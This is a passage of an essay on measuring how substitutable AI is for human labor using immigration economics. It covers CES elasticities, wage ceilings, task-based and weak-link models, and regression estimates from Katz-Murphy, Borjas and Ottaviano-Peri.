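# Measuring how substitutable AI is for human labor with the methods of immigration economics

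## How economists think about one group of workers replacing another

The substitutability of artificial intelligence (AI) for human labor is how easily employers can use AI systems in place of people and still get the same work done. Economists have little experience measuring this for AI, but researchers who study immigration have spent about forty years estimating how readily employers replace one group of workers with another. They express the result as a single number, the elasticity of substitution, and still disagree about its value for immigrants and natives. Their equations can be applied to any two groups of workers, and one of those groups can be AI.

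### Labor demand and supply shocks

In the textbook model, an employer keeps hiring as long as the next worker adds more to revenue than to costs. A bakery with two ovens gains a lot from its third baker but much less from its tenth, who mostly waits for an oven, so each additional baker is worth a slightly lower wage than the one before. Labor demand, the relation between the wage and the number of workers employers want, therefore slopes downward. If more people look for work and nothing else changes, employers will hire them all only if wages fall.

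A supply shock is a rise in available labor that local demand did not cause. When people move to a city because its firms are booming, employment and wages rise together, and it can look as if the newcomers raised pay. Refugees from a war come for reasons that have little to do with wages in the place where they land, so a later change in wages there is better evidence of their effect. A sudden increase in robots or software that do workers' jobs is also a supply shock if it originates outside the market under study.

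Dustmann and Schönberg (2025), in *Linking Empirical Evidence to Theory*, set out the standard version of the theory, in which immigrants only add to the workforce. It leaves out the goods immigrants buy and the firms they start, and it holds technology and product prices constant. Johnson's 1980 model is even simpler. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, it assumes that immigrants and natives are perfect substitutes, that immigrants work whatever the wage, and that they neither invest nor bring capital with them. Students using the notes then redraw the picture for the case where immigrants spend money and make some natives more productive.

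### Substitutes and complements

Two groups of workers are substitutes when more of one makes the other less valuable to employers, and complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. Bricklayers from abroad compete with local bricklayers but may well help local architects, since more construction means more buildings to design.

In the standard model, as Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler (2016) describe it in *The Impact of Immigration*, an inflow of one type of labor lowers the wages of natives of the same type, both in absolute terms and relative to everyone else. It also raises the productivity of capital, meaning machines and buildings. This is the basis for the common view that immigration may hurt people whose skills are most like the immigrants' and benefit people with different skills. However, it is hard to decide which workers count as the same type. Ottaviano and Peri,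 in *Rethinking the Effects of Immigration on Wages*, estimated that even immigrants and natives of the same sex, schooling and experience are imperfect substitutes, because they choose different occupations and have different skills.

Machines, too, can be substitutes or complements. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives self-checkout machines as substitutes for cashiers and autopilot systems as complements to pilots. A single technology can be both at once. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes labor demand as a balance between two forces: technology takes over tasks that people now do, as happened to telephone operators, and it can also create demand for other work.

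### The elasticity of substitution

The words "substitute" and "complement" describe the direction of the relationship between two inputs, and the elasticity of substitution measures its size. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose a firm uses equal hours of two kinds of labor, and the first becomes 1% cheaper relative to the second. At an elasticity of 2, the firm will use about 2% more hours of the first kind than the second. At an elasticity of 20, it will use about 20% more.

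A few values help to fix the scale:

- At zero, the firm needs the two inputs in rigid proportions, as with one driver per truck, and a change in price has no effect on the mix.
- At one, the change in quantities exactly offsets the change in price, so the firm's spending splits between the two inputs in the same proportions as before. Economists know this case as the Cobb-Douglas production function.
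- At infinity, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and a firm free to choose buys only the one that gives more work for the money.

Growth economists long relied on the middle case. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, it implies that labor's share of national income stays constant however technology changes, but that share has declined in the advanced economies since the 1980s. Economists turned to the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, a more flexible formula in which the elasticity can take any value from zero up but stays the same at every mix of inputs.

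### From the CES formula to relative wages

Borjas (2009), in *The Analytics of the Wage Effect of Immigration*, writes the formula for two groups of workers as follows:

L = [θ₁L₁^β + θ₂L₂^β]^(1/β)

L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers in the two groups, and L is the total amount of effective labor they supply together. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ add up to one and reflect how much each group contributes. The exponent β, which cannot exceed 1, determines the elasticity of substitution σ:

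σ = 1/(1 − β)

To get from here to wages, take a competitive market, in which a worker's wage equals the value of what one more such worker adds. An extra worker in group 1 adds some effective labor, and each unit of effective labor has a value W to employers. Differentiating the formula with respect to L₁ and multiplying by W gives the wage of group 1, and the same steps for L₂ give the wage of group 2:

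w₁ = W × θ₁ × L^(1−β) × L₁^(β−1)

w₂ = W × θ₂ × L^(1−β) × L₂^(β−1)

Now divide the first line by the second. W and L appear in both and cancel. Because β − 1 equals −1/σ, what remains is

w₁/w₂ = (θ₁/θ₂) × (L₁/L₂)^(−1/σ)

or, in logarithms,

log(w₁/w₂) = log(θ₁/θ₂) − (1/σ) × log(L₁/L₂)

This is the relative wage equation, and most of the immigration literature uses some form of it. The elasticity σ describes how quantities respond to a change in prices. Immigration researchers observe a change in quantities, the arrival of workers, and look for the response of wages, so they estimate the inverse elasticity, 1/σ.

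Suppose group 1 grows by 10% relative to group 2 while the weights stay the same. With σ = 2, the inverse elasticity is 0.5, and the relative wage of group 1 falls by about 5%. With σ = 20, the inverse elasticity is 0.05, and the relative wage falls by about 0.5%. (The exact figures are 4.7% and 0.48%; the rounder ones treat percentage changes as changes in logarithms, which works well when they are small.) A fall of half a percent is hard to detect in wage data because many other things change pay by more than that.

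As σ rises further, the effect shrinks toward zero. In the limit, β equals 1 and the formula becomes a weighted sum, L = θ₁L₁ + θ₂L₂. The relative wage is then θ₁/θ₂, however many workers either group has. The groups are now perfect substitutes, which means that workers from one can replace workers from the other at a constant rate, though not necessarily one for one. If θ₁ is half of θ₂, it always takes two workers from group 1 to replace one from group 2, and a worker in group 1 earns half as much.

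When two groups are perfect substitutes, an inflow into one does not change their *relative* wages. Both wages may still fall, by the same percentage, because the new workers compete equally with everyone in both groups. To know whether wages fall at all, one has to look at W, which canceled out of the derivation above.

### Why capital matters

Borjas starts with a single kind of labor, in an economy where doubling both capital and labor doubles output. The wage then depends only on how much capital there is per unit of labor. Labor's share of income in the United States was around 0.7 for some decades, which leaves 0.3 for capital. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, a 10% rise in the workforce lowers the wage by about 3%, as long as the stock of machines and buildings stays the same.

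The capital stock eventually adjusts to a larger workforce. If the workforce grows by 10%, there are more workers per machine and each machine becomes more profitable, so investors add machines until the return on capital falls back to its old level. By then the capital stock has also grown by 10%, each worker has as much equipment as before, and the average wage is back where it started. Dustmann and Schönberg give a formula for the cases between fixed capital and full adjustment. If α is capital's share of output and λ measures how steeply the price of capital rises as firms use more of it, a 1% rise in labor changes the average wage by −αλ/(1 − α + λ) percent. With α at 0.3 and λ at 1, a 10% rise in the workforce lowers the average wage by about 1.8%, while with λ at zero the wage does not change. Both results assume that investors are free to add capital, and the formula doesn't show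 how long that takes.

With two groups of workers, the average and the gap between them come apart. Borjas shows that the percentage change in a group's wage is the change in the average wage plus (1/σ) × (m − m₁), where m₁ is the percentage growth of that group and m is the growth of effective labor as a whole. Take two groups that each earn half of all wages. Group 1 grows by 10% and group 2 does not grow, so effective labor rises by 5%. His equation then gives these wage changes:

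| Elasticity between the groups | Group 1, capital unchanged | Group 2, capital unchanged | Group 1, capital fully adjusted | Group 2, capital fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.0% | +1.0% | −2.5% | +2.5% |
| 20 | −1.75% | −1.25% | −0.25% | +0.25% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | −1.5% | −1.5% | 0 | 0 |

The second column, for workers whose own numbers have not changed, matters most. These workers lose from the inflow only when the newcomers are close substitutes for them and capital has not yet adjusted. While capital is fixed, they gain at an elasticity of 2 and lose at 20. Once capital has caught up, they do not lose at any elasticity, even when the newcomers are perfect substitutes.

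Many published simulations report that immigration left the average wage unchanged in the long run. But economists who run them have nearly always assumed constant returns to scale and a full adjustment of capital, and those assumptions alone force the average effect to zero. Borjas, himself an immigration economist, writes that on this point the studies are "simply regurgitating the constraints imposed by factor demand theory". The data affect the estimated wage gap between groups, but not the long-run average.

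The zero effect also depends on demand for goods growing in step with the workforce. Borjas considers immigrants who send much of their pay home, so that doubling the workforce expands the pool of customers by only 80%. In his example, a 10% inflow then permanently lowers wages by about 1.2%, measured against the price of imported goods. This case is relevant to AI because AI doesn't buy goods, although the people who own or sell it do.

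### AI as a new group of workers

Three terms from computing come up often in this subject. An AI *model* is a program, trained on large amounts of data, that turns an input, such as a written request, into an output, such as a report or software. (Economists also use "model" for a set of equations; the meaning is usually clear from context.) An *agent* is an AI model with the tools and freedom to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and correcting its own errors. A *token* is a small piece of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads or writes. Suppliers commonly charge by the token, so tokens are AI's closest equivalent to billable hours, although two tasks that use the same number of tokens may differ greatly in value.

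In the CES formula, L₁ can represent AI instead of people, because a group enters the formula only through the amount of work it supplies and the weight of that work in production, and AI has both. Employers can also choose between AI and people much as they choose between two groups of workers. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reports that Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, after trying recent AI tools, realized that she no longer needed anyone for the basic research she used to give to students and recent graduates. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, argues that hiring an "AI worker" and buying AI software are the same economic event, since either way a firm fills a position at some cost per period. Borjas and Freeman set a precedent for this approach in *From Immigrants to Robots*, where they treated shipments of industrial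 robots as a supply shock and compared their effects with those of immigrants.

Fofanah built a simulated labor market on this idea, with 300 human job seekers, 25 firms and AI systems that apply for the same jobs. AI's entry raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when it cost as much as a person. The increase was smaller at the lower price because firms expanded and hired people for some of the new positions. It also depended on how strongly demand for the firms' products responded to prices. With AI at the lower price, unemployment rose by 7.2 points when demand responded weakly and by almost nothing when it responded strongly. Fofanah chose the parameters for illustration and held wages constant, so these figures are not forecasts and leave out the wage changes that the CES equation describes. The simulation still suggests that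 the price of AI alone is not enough to predict job losses.

Several recent papers put AI into the CES formula directly, and their results depend almost entirely on σ. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) finds that cheaper AI reduces the demand for formal labor if σ is above one and increases it if σ is below one. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI starts to lower wages when σ passes 1/α, which is about 3.3 if capital's share, α, is 0.3. The thresholds differ because they depend on whether firms expand as AI gets cheaper. If firms spend a constant sum on AI and labor together, the threshold is one, since above it a growing part of that sum goes to AI. If cheaper AI lets firms expand, human workers can gain at somewhat higher elasticities. The second threshold also applies to the table above. If AI is group 1, people are group 2 and other capital is unchanged, people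 gain when σ is 2 and lose when it is 20, and the switch comes at 3.3.

Whether AI falls on one side or the other of either line is an empirical question, and the papers have little evidence to answer it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* places the reversal beyond the range that the evidence supports. But *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites Oberfield and Raval's elasticity estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and adds that it concerns traditional capital such as machinery. Such estimates are weak grounds for ruling out a high elasticity for AI, because a lathe cannot take over its operator's whole job, while an AI agent may be able to take over much of a research assistant's. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers the extreme case, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology able to stand in for human workers in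 every task.

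## Choosing what to measure

An AI system that can do everything a worker does may still cost too much to use, and a system that can do only part of the job may still end up with most of the work. So "can AI replace this person?" is too vague a question to measure. It mixes up three quantities:

- The *rate of exchange* is the number of hours of human work that one unit of AI work replaces. The unit can be a dollar's worth of AI, a million tokens or an hour of an agent's running time.
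- The *elasticity of substitution* describes how strongly the mix of AI and people responds to their relative price.
- The *relative cost* is the price of the AI work that replaces one human hour, divided by the hourly wage. Below one, AI is cheaper.

Suppose an hour of an agent's time costs $6 and replaces 20 minutes of a translator's work. The rate of exchange is one third, so replacing a full hour of the translator's work costs $18. If the translator earns $30 an hour, the relative cost is 0.6. In a country where translators earn $15 an hour, the same agent has a relative cost of 1.2, and employers have no reason to buy it.

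If the rate stays at one third however much work the agent takes on, the agent and the translator are perfect substitutes. Employers in the low-wage country still buy no AI while the agent's price is above $5, then drop all their translators once it falls below that. Spending nothing on AI is therefore not evidence that AI is a poor substitute.

Even very capable AI may be too expensive to use for some jobs. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work, and finds that people may still do some of it because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the argument, much of what people do for a living is not important enough to bother replacing.

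An imperfect substitute can still take over most of a job. If AI and people enter the CES formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 2, and an hour of AI work costs a tenth as much as a human hour, the firm uses 10², or 100, hours of AI for every human hour and spends 91% of its money on AI. With equal amounts of both, one more AI hour would replace one human hour. At 100 to 1, one more AI hour replaces only a tenth of a human hour, which matches its relative price, so the firm stops adding AI there. Because the rate of exchange between imperfect substitutes depends on the mix, anyone who reports the rate should also report the mix at which they measured it.

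### The wage ceiling

If AI is a perfect substitute for labor, its price limits the wage. Suppose $1 of AI always replaces half an hour of work, so replacing a full hour costs $2. The hourly wage then cannot stay above $2, because employers can get the same work from AI for that price. In general, if a unit of AI costs p and replaces e hours of work, the hourly wage cannot stay above p/e.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* contains the same relation: as the elasticity approaches infinity, the rental price of AI becomes equal to the rate of exchange times the wage. The equation doesn't determine which of the two prices adjusts. If chips or electricity are scarce, employers bid up the price of AI toward the cost of the people it replaces. If suppliers can keep adding AI at a constant cost, wages must fall. In Restrepo's model, computing power keeps growing, and wages converge to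 the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work.

The wage ceiling differs from one kind of work to another. In Restrepo's slides on the model, people and computing power are perfect substitutes in every kind of work, but the rate at which one replaces the other varies. If $1 of AI replaces half an hour of bookkeeping but only two minutes of plumbing, the ceiling is $2 an hour for bookkeepers and $30 an hour for plumbers. A bookkeeper who can retrain as a plumber isn't limited to $2 an hour.

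When AI and human labor are imperfect substitutes, the price of AI does not set a fixed ceiling on human wages. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the remaining human hours become harder to replace as they become scarcer, so some employer will always pay more than the AI price for a few of them.

### Substitution within and between tasks

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and AI can be a perfect substitute for people in one of them without being a perfect substitute for the whole worker. The task model, which Pascual Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu developed from earlier work on automation, keeps the two levels apart. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, gives the example of a car, which somebody has to design, assemble and weld. Inside each task, workers and machines simply add up:

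amount of the task done = (worker productivity × hours) + (machine productivity × machines)

This makes machines and people perfect substitutes, so the firm gives the task to whichever is cheaper per unit of work. Restrepo justifies the assumption by pointing out that a welding robot can replace people at welding car parts. He adds that economists can relax the assumption where a machine needs someone to tend it, or where customers prefer a human.

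The finished tasks then combine through a CES formula with its own elasticity, which Restrepo calls λ. If λ is below one, tasks are complements, so more welding is of little use to a carmaker without more design and assembly. The overall elasticity between machines and labor in a firm is larger than λ because the firm responds to higher wages in two ways. It shifts toward the tasks that machines already do, and it also switches to machines for a few tasks where people had been only slightly cheaper. The sum of the two responses can still be below one.

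Restrepo shows that when a machine becomes able to do a task for the first time and a firm adopts it, labor's share of income in that firm falls whether the overall elasticity is above or below one. In the CES formula for two groups, this is a change in the weights θ₁ and θ₂. The elasticity σ describes what happens when prices change and the weights stay fixed, in which case a σ below one means that cheaper machines raise labor's share. Oberfield and Raval's estimates, all below one, therefore don't rule out automation as a cause of labor's falling share. AI regularly becomes able to do new tasks, so even an accurate estimate of σ from past prices can miss a large part of its effect.

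A good measurement should also show how much cheaper AI is than a worker. A machine that is 5% cheaper takes over the task just as completely as one that is 95% cheaper, but it adds far less to output, and higher output creates demand for other workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines with small savings "so-so" technologies. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation by AI can be good for workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms them.

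### Weak links

A small example shows how much depends on substitution between tasks. Take a firm with two tasks of equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5 between them. The exponent in the CES formula is then −1, and output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task. With one unit of each, output is 1. Now let AI do the first task in ever larger amounts while people keep doing one unit of the second. The term 0.5/x₁ shrinks toward zero, and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Even if the first task becomes free and unlimited, output at most doubles. The table compares this with an elasticity of 2.

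| Amount of the first task | Output, elasticity 0.5 | First task's share of income, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 2 | First task's share of income, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 4.33 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30.25 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% | Unlimited | 100% |

At the lower elasticity, nearly all the income goes to the people doing the second task, although AI does far more work than they do. The limit of 2 assumes the amount of the second task stays fixed. If everyone who used to do the first task moves to the second and is equally good at it, the limit rises to 4.

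Economists call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits total output. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes this example from Charles Jones of Stanford. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build the idea into a task model and fit it to US data going back to 1950. In the model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

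That value is an assumption, which Jones and Tonetti support in two ways. The first is with estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues suggests 0.3, and newer studies suggest 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these numbers as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, which is smaller than the overall elasticity. The second is with the share of US business income paid for computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet that share rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. This is consistent with the second and third columns of the table. Computers also took over new tasks in those years, which should have raised their share, so the decline is fairly strong evidence for complementarity. But those computers could do only a limited range of tasks, and the data,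 published in 2024, miss most of the recent spending on AI.

It would help to have a more precise estimate of the elasticity, λ, than that it is below one. In the two-task example, output can grow by at most a factor of 2^(λ/(1−λ)), which is about 1.35 when λ is 0.3, 2 when it is 0.5 and 512 when it is 0.9. The tasks are complements at all three values because they are below one, but only the first two would hold the economy back much in practice.

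Using a value of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call these numbers preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to compile a record of which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they describe as "heroic".

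The weak-link argument requires that some essential tasks stay with people, or at least with something that improves slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth will accelerate once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering when the weak links are no longer human labor. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links. The two camps could agree on an elasticity of 0.3 and still expect very different futures if only one of them thinks AI will soon do the last tasks. A measurement program therefore needs both an elasticity and a list of the tasks AI still cannot do.

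### Where published elasticities come from

Few people have tried to estimate the elasticity between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't. Matthew Barnett tried in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), using data from the COVID-19 pandemic. He assumed that AI would first take over work that people can do entirely from home on a computer. To measure how much work that is, he had the language model GPT-4o sort the tasks in O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. About 34% of tasks could be done remotely, but in only 13% of occupations was this true of all five of the most important tasks, so few whole jobs would disappear. Barnett then modeled AI as an enormous increase in the number of remote workers in the CES formula, and the result depends on the elasticity between remote and in-person work.

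In 2020, roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home. GDP fell by 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had predicted. Barnett reasons that output would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work. When he fitted the formula to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, which he advises readers to take "with a huge grain of salt". He also used college-educated and other workers as a stand-in for remote and in-person work. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates for those two groups found mostly values between 1 and 3, and about 4 after correcting for publication bias. His pessimistic value, 0.5, comes from models of how readily people give up food for other goods.

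In both of his scenarios, Barnett assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers find in-person work. With 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, US GDP roughly doubles if the elasticity is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if it is 10. At 0.5, much of the gain comes from the people who change jobs. If nobody did, output in the formula would level off at about 1.5 times its original level.

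Critics have objected to both the data and the formula. The work that moved online in 2020 was best suited to it, so it provides little evidence about surgery or bricklaying, and government stimulus supported GDP in the same months. Barnett concedes that the statistics may have missed a drop in quality, for instance when doctors saw patients by video, and that many tasks may have been doable remotely all along. In that case, the pandemic is better evidence of the number of such tasks than of the elasticity.

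I find no comparable concession on the formula, where the objection is more serious.

An elasticity describes how firms respond near the mix they already use, but Barnett applies one estimated from a shift of a third of the workforce to a thousandfold increase in remote work. An economy might consist of accountants, who work mostly on computers, and bricklayers, who mostly don't, with customers who switch easily between their services. When remote work first becomes cheap, customers buy more accounting and output grows fast. But accountants also have to do some work in person, and once remote work costs almost nothing, only the in-person work limits their output. One simulation of such an economy starts with an overall elasticity slightly above 10 and a remote share of 34%, and its output levels off at about 2.3 times the starting value.

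Most macroeconomic models of AI assume an elasticity of substitution rather than estimate it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* uses 2 for AI and labor because direct estimates are scarce and 2 is above most estimates for ordinary capital. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* uses 1.5 and 0.8 because there are no direct estimates for Latin America, the region it models. In that model, once investment and consumer demand have adjusted, cheaper AI reduces formal employment if the elasticity is above about 1.35. The paper's plausible range is 0.8 to 1.6, so the model cannot settle whether cheaper AI creates or destroys formal jobs. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, uses a single constant parameter, though its developers acknowledge that the real patterns are likely to be richer and to change over time.

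Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, start from measured costs instead. They study computer vision, where a firm pays once to train a model for its task and then a small amount each time it uses the model. They estimate both costs using a training experiment. A large firm can spread the training cost over many more images than a small one, so the same system may be cheaper than people at one company and more expensive at another. The elasticity of substitution between AI and labor then follows from the costs and the scale of the task. This approach needs detailed cost data for every type of work, but it gives researchers an estimate they can check instead of a guess.

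### Horses, engines and people

Many arguments about AI and wages use horses as an example. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the US horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1950 it had fallen 70% from its peak, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Horses did well in the first decades of the steam engine, and the gasoline tractors of the 1900s were still huge and an imperfect substitute for them. An estimate of the elasticity of substitution between horses and engines made in 1905 would therefore have been badly wrong for 1950.

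Tabarrok (2025), in *What about the horses*, argues that people will fare better than horses did because AI is not a perfect substitute for them. By Tabarrok's definition, a perfect substitute replaces workers at the same rate in every task, so an AI system that does the work of 10 software engineers must also do the work of 10 mechanics and 10 piano teachers. Engines came close to being perfect substitutes for horses because they were about 100 times better at everything horses did. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so people can specialize where its lead over them is smallest, which economists call comparative advantage.

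Readers of the essay replied that a constant rate is irrelevant. One imagined an engine with 100 times the horsepower of a horse but only 10 times the torque. The rates differ, but a buyer would still choose the engine for either purpose. Another pointed out that raising a new worker takes about 20 years, while starting another copy of an AI system takes about 20 minutes. Comparative advantage protects workers most when AI is scarce and has to be saved for the tasks it does best.

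The highest wage ceiling among the tasks a person could do is more useful to measure than whether substitution is perfect. Suppose $1 of AI replaces an hour of programming but only three minutes of piano teaching, and suppliers can add as much AI as anyone wants at that price. The ceilings are then $1 an hour for programmers and $20 for piano teachers, so people teach the piano, as comparative advantage predicts. If AI becomes ten times cheaper at everything, people still have their comparative advantage in piano teaching, but the ceiling there falls to $2 an hour. Whether they can live on that depends on how far AI has also lowered the prices of food and housing. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise concludes that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any given level. Different rates of exchange across tasks therefore help workers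 only if the ceiling in their best task is high enough.

Tabarrok also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new machines, and that people own the AI and will spend part of the income from it on things that other people make. Albrecht develops the point about spending, arguing that human labor would become worthless only if every dollar spent passed through the whole supply chain without reaching a worker. Suppose AI did all the work in 85% of the economy, and 30% of spending in the other 15%, which might include elder care and live performance, went to labor. Workers would still receive at least 4.5% of all income, well above zero but far below the roughly 70% that labor used to receive in the United States. Total pay would fall unless the economy grew almost sixteenfold.

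The economist Philip Trammell doubts that even the 15% would last, because AI keeps adding new products that compete with human services for people's money and time. Albrecht takes this objection seriously but answers that people have so far spent more on services as they got richer, and that buyers in experiments paid a larger premium for exclusive art when a human had made it. Measuring the elasticity between AI and labor inside firms would not settle this disagreement, because the outcome depends on what customers want to buy.

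## Estimating an elasticity from wages and employment

Labor economists estimate an elasticity of substitution from data that governments already collect on how much each group of workers earns and how many hours it works. By the relative wage equation, if one group grows 1% faster than another, its relative wage should fall by 1/σ percent. Estimating σ is hard because employers' demand for the two groups changes in the same years.

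### College and high-school workers

Katz and Murphy produced the best-known estimate in 1992. They used the Current Population Survey (CPS), a large US household survey, to follow college and high-school workers from 1963 to 1987. Their regression, which Ottaviano and Peri (2008) repeat in *Immigration and National Wages*, is

log(w_H/w_L) = a + b × year − (1/σ) × log(N_H/N_L)

Here w_H and w_L are the average weekly wages of college and high-school workers, and N_H and N_L are their hours. The term b × year is a linear trend representing steadily growing demand for graduates. If the number of graduates and their relative pay both rise for some years, a researcher who omits the trend may conclude that a larger supply raises wages. Katz and Murphy estimate 1/σ at 0.709, so σ is about 1.4.

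Some workers fit neither the college nor the high-school group. Katz and Murphy counted an hour worked by someone who had started but not finished college as 0.69 of a college hour plus 0.29 of a high-school hour. The way these workers are grouped can change the estimate substantially. Ottaviano and Peri extended the data to 2006 and got an elasticity of 1.9 with this split, but 3.1 when they put all these workers in the college group.

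Card and Lemieux (2001) also allowed for age, because a 25-year-old graduate may be a poor replacement for a 55-year-old one. Dustmann and Schönberg report Card and Lemieux's elasticity between college and high-school men as 2 to 2.5. A 10% increase in college labor lowers the relative wage of graduates by about 7% if σ is 1.4 and by 4% if σ is 2.5.

### Sorting workers into skill cells

Two groups give only one observation per year, which is too few to find the effect of immigration. Comparing cities gives more observations, but workers and firms can move between cities and spread the effect across the country. *The Labor Demand Curve Is Downward Sloping* (Borjas, 2003) instead divides the national labor market by education and experience, since people cannot easily change their age or schooling.

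Borjas divided workers into four education groups: no high school diploma, a diploma, some college, and a college degree. He split each into eight five-year experience groups, which makes 32 skill cells. The census doesn't record experience, so Borjas assumed that people start work at 17, 19, 21 or 23, depending on their schooling, and subtracted the starting age from their current age. Under this rule, a 40-year-old college graduate has 17 years of experience. The data came from the censuses of 1960 to 1990 and, for 2000, from the CPS. Five dates and 32 cells give 160 observations.

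Estimating the elasticity requires a quantity (hours worked) and a price (the wage) for each cell, and the samples for the two differ slightly. For hours, Ottaviano and Peri include everyone aged 18 or older who worked at least one week in the previous year, and multiply weeks worked by hours per week. For wages, they drop the self-employed, whose income is partly a return on their business, and weight each person's weekly wage by hours worked, so that part-timers count for less.

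The method works only if immigration affects some cells more than others. In 2000, immigrants made up half of the men without a diploma who had 10 to 20 years of experience, but only about a fifth of those with less than five. The cells group workers imperfectly, since many immigrants work in jobs below their qualifications and employers value experience from abroad differently. Borjas estimated that a year of work abroad was worth only 0.4 of a native's year. Re-sorting the immigrants accordingly changed the results somewhat but not their sign.

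Borjas first regressed native wages on the immigrant share of each cell. An inflow that enlarged a cell by 10% lowered the weekly wages of native men there by about 4%. In separate regressions for each education group, the effect was negative for three groups and positive but imprecisely estimated for college graduates. Borjas suspected that the positive estimate reflected changes in demand for graduates that the regression could not control for.

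The 4% is a partial effect, a change relative to other cells. Dustmann and Schönberg explain that the regression removes any wage change common to all cells, or to all experience groups with the same education. If immigration had lowered every wage in the country by 5%, the regression would not have shown it. A researcher needs a production function that connects the cells to get from the partial effect to the total effect.

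### One regression for each layer

In a nested CES production function, small groups combine into larger ones. The version in *Immigration and National Wages* has these layers, from the outside in:

- Capital and total labor combine into output.
- Education groups combine into total labor, with elasticity σₑ.
- Experience groups combine into each education group, with elasticity σₓ.
- Immigrants and natives combine into each skill cell, with elasticity σₘ.

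Borjas simply added immigrants and natives together within a cell, which amounts to assuming that σₘ is infinite. The other layers have the CES form. For example, the labor supplied by education group i is

Lᵢ = [aᵢ₁Lᵢ₁^β + aᵢ₂Lᵢ₂^β + … + aᵢ₈Lᵢ₈^β]^(1/β), with β = 1 − 1/σₓ

where Lᵢ₁ to Lᵢ₈ are the hours of its experience groups and the weights a reflect their productivity. The nesting saves a great deal of estimation. As Borjas points out, a general formula for 32 cells and capital would have 561 parameters, whereas his needs three elasticities. The price is that some unlike pairs have to share a number. In Borjas's version, people without a diploma are as poor a substitute for high school graduates as they are for college graduates.

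Estimation starts with the innermost layer, because the hours in each larger group depend on how the smaller ones combine. Ottaviano and Peri compare immigrants and natives in the same cell:

log(w_F/w_D) = cᵢⱼ − (1/σₘ) × log(F/D)

F and D are the hours worked by foreign-born and domestic workers with education i and experience j, and w_F and w_D are their wages. The 32 constants cᵢⱼ are fixed effects, which capture whatever stays the same in each cell over time, such as a lasting pay gap due to language. A boom in demand for young graduates cancels out if it raises immigrant and native pay by the same percentage. Using data from 1960 to 2006, Ottaviano and Peri found a 1/σₘ of about 0.05, so σₘ is about 20. If AI took the immigrants' place in this equation, F would be the amount of AI work in each cell and w_F would be its price, but no census records either.

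At the next layer, the question is how a cell's wage responds to its hours:

log wᵢⱼₜ = dₜ + dᵢₜ + dᵢⱼ − (1/σₓ) × log Lᵢⱼₜ

The equation follows from the nesting. An extra worker adds to the labor of an education group, which adds to total labor and then to output. The worker's effect on output is the product of the effects at each step, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The year fixed effects dₜ control for changes in technology, capital and total labor. The education-by-year effects dᵢₜ control for changes in the demand for each education group and in its overall size, and the effects dᵢⱼ control for lasting productivity differences between cells. The remaining variation shows whether, say, mid-career graduates lose pay relative to other graduates when their numbers grow unusually fast.

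Wages also affect hours, because people work more when pay is good. Both papers therefore use immigrant labor in each cell as an instrument, a variable that changes total hours but should have no other link to wages. Borjas concedes that immigrants also go where pay is high, so the method probably understates the fall in wages. His coefficient of −0.288 gives a σₓ of 3.5, slightly below the 3.8 to 4.9 that Card and Lemieux found between age groups in the United States. Ottaviano and Peri prefer values of 6 to 8.

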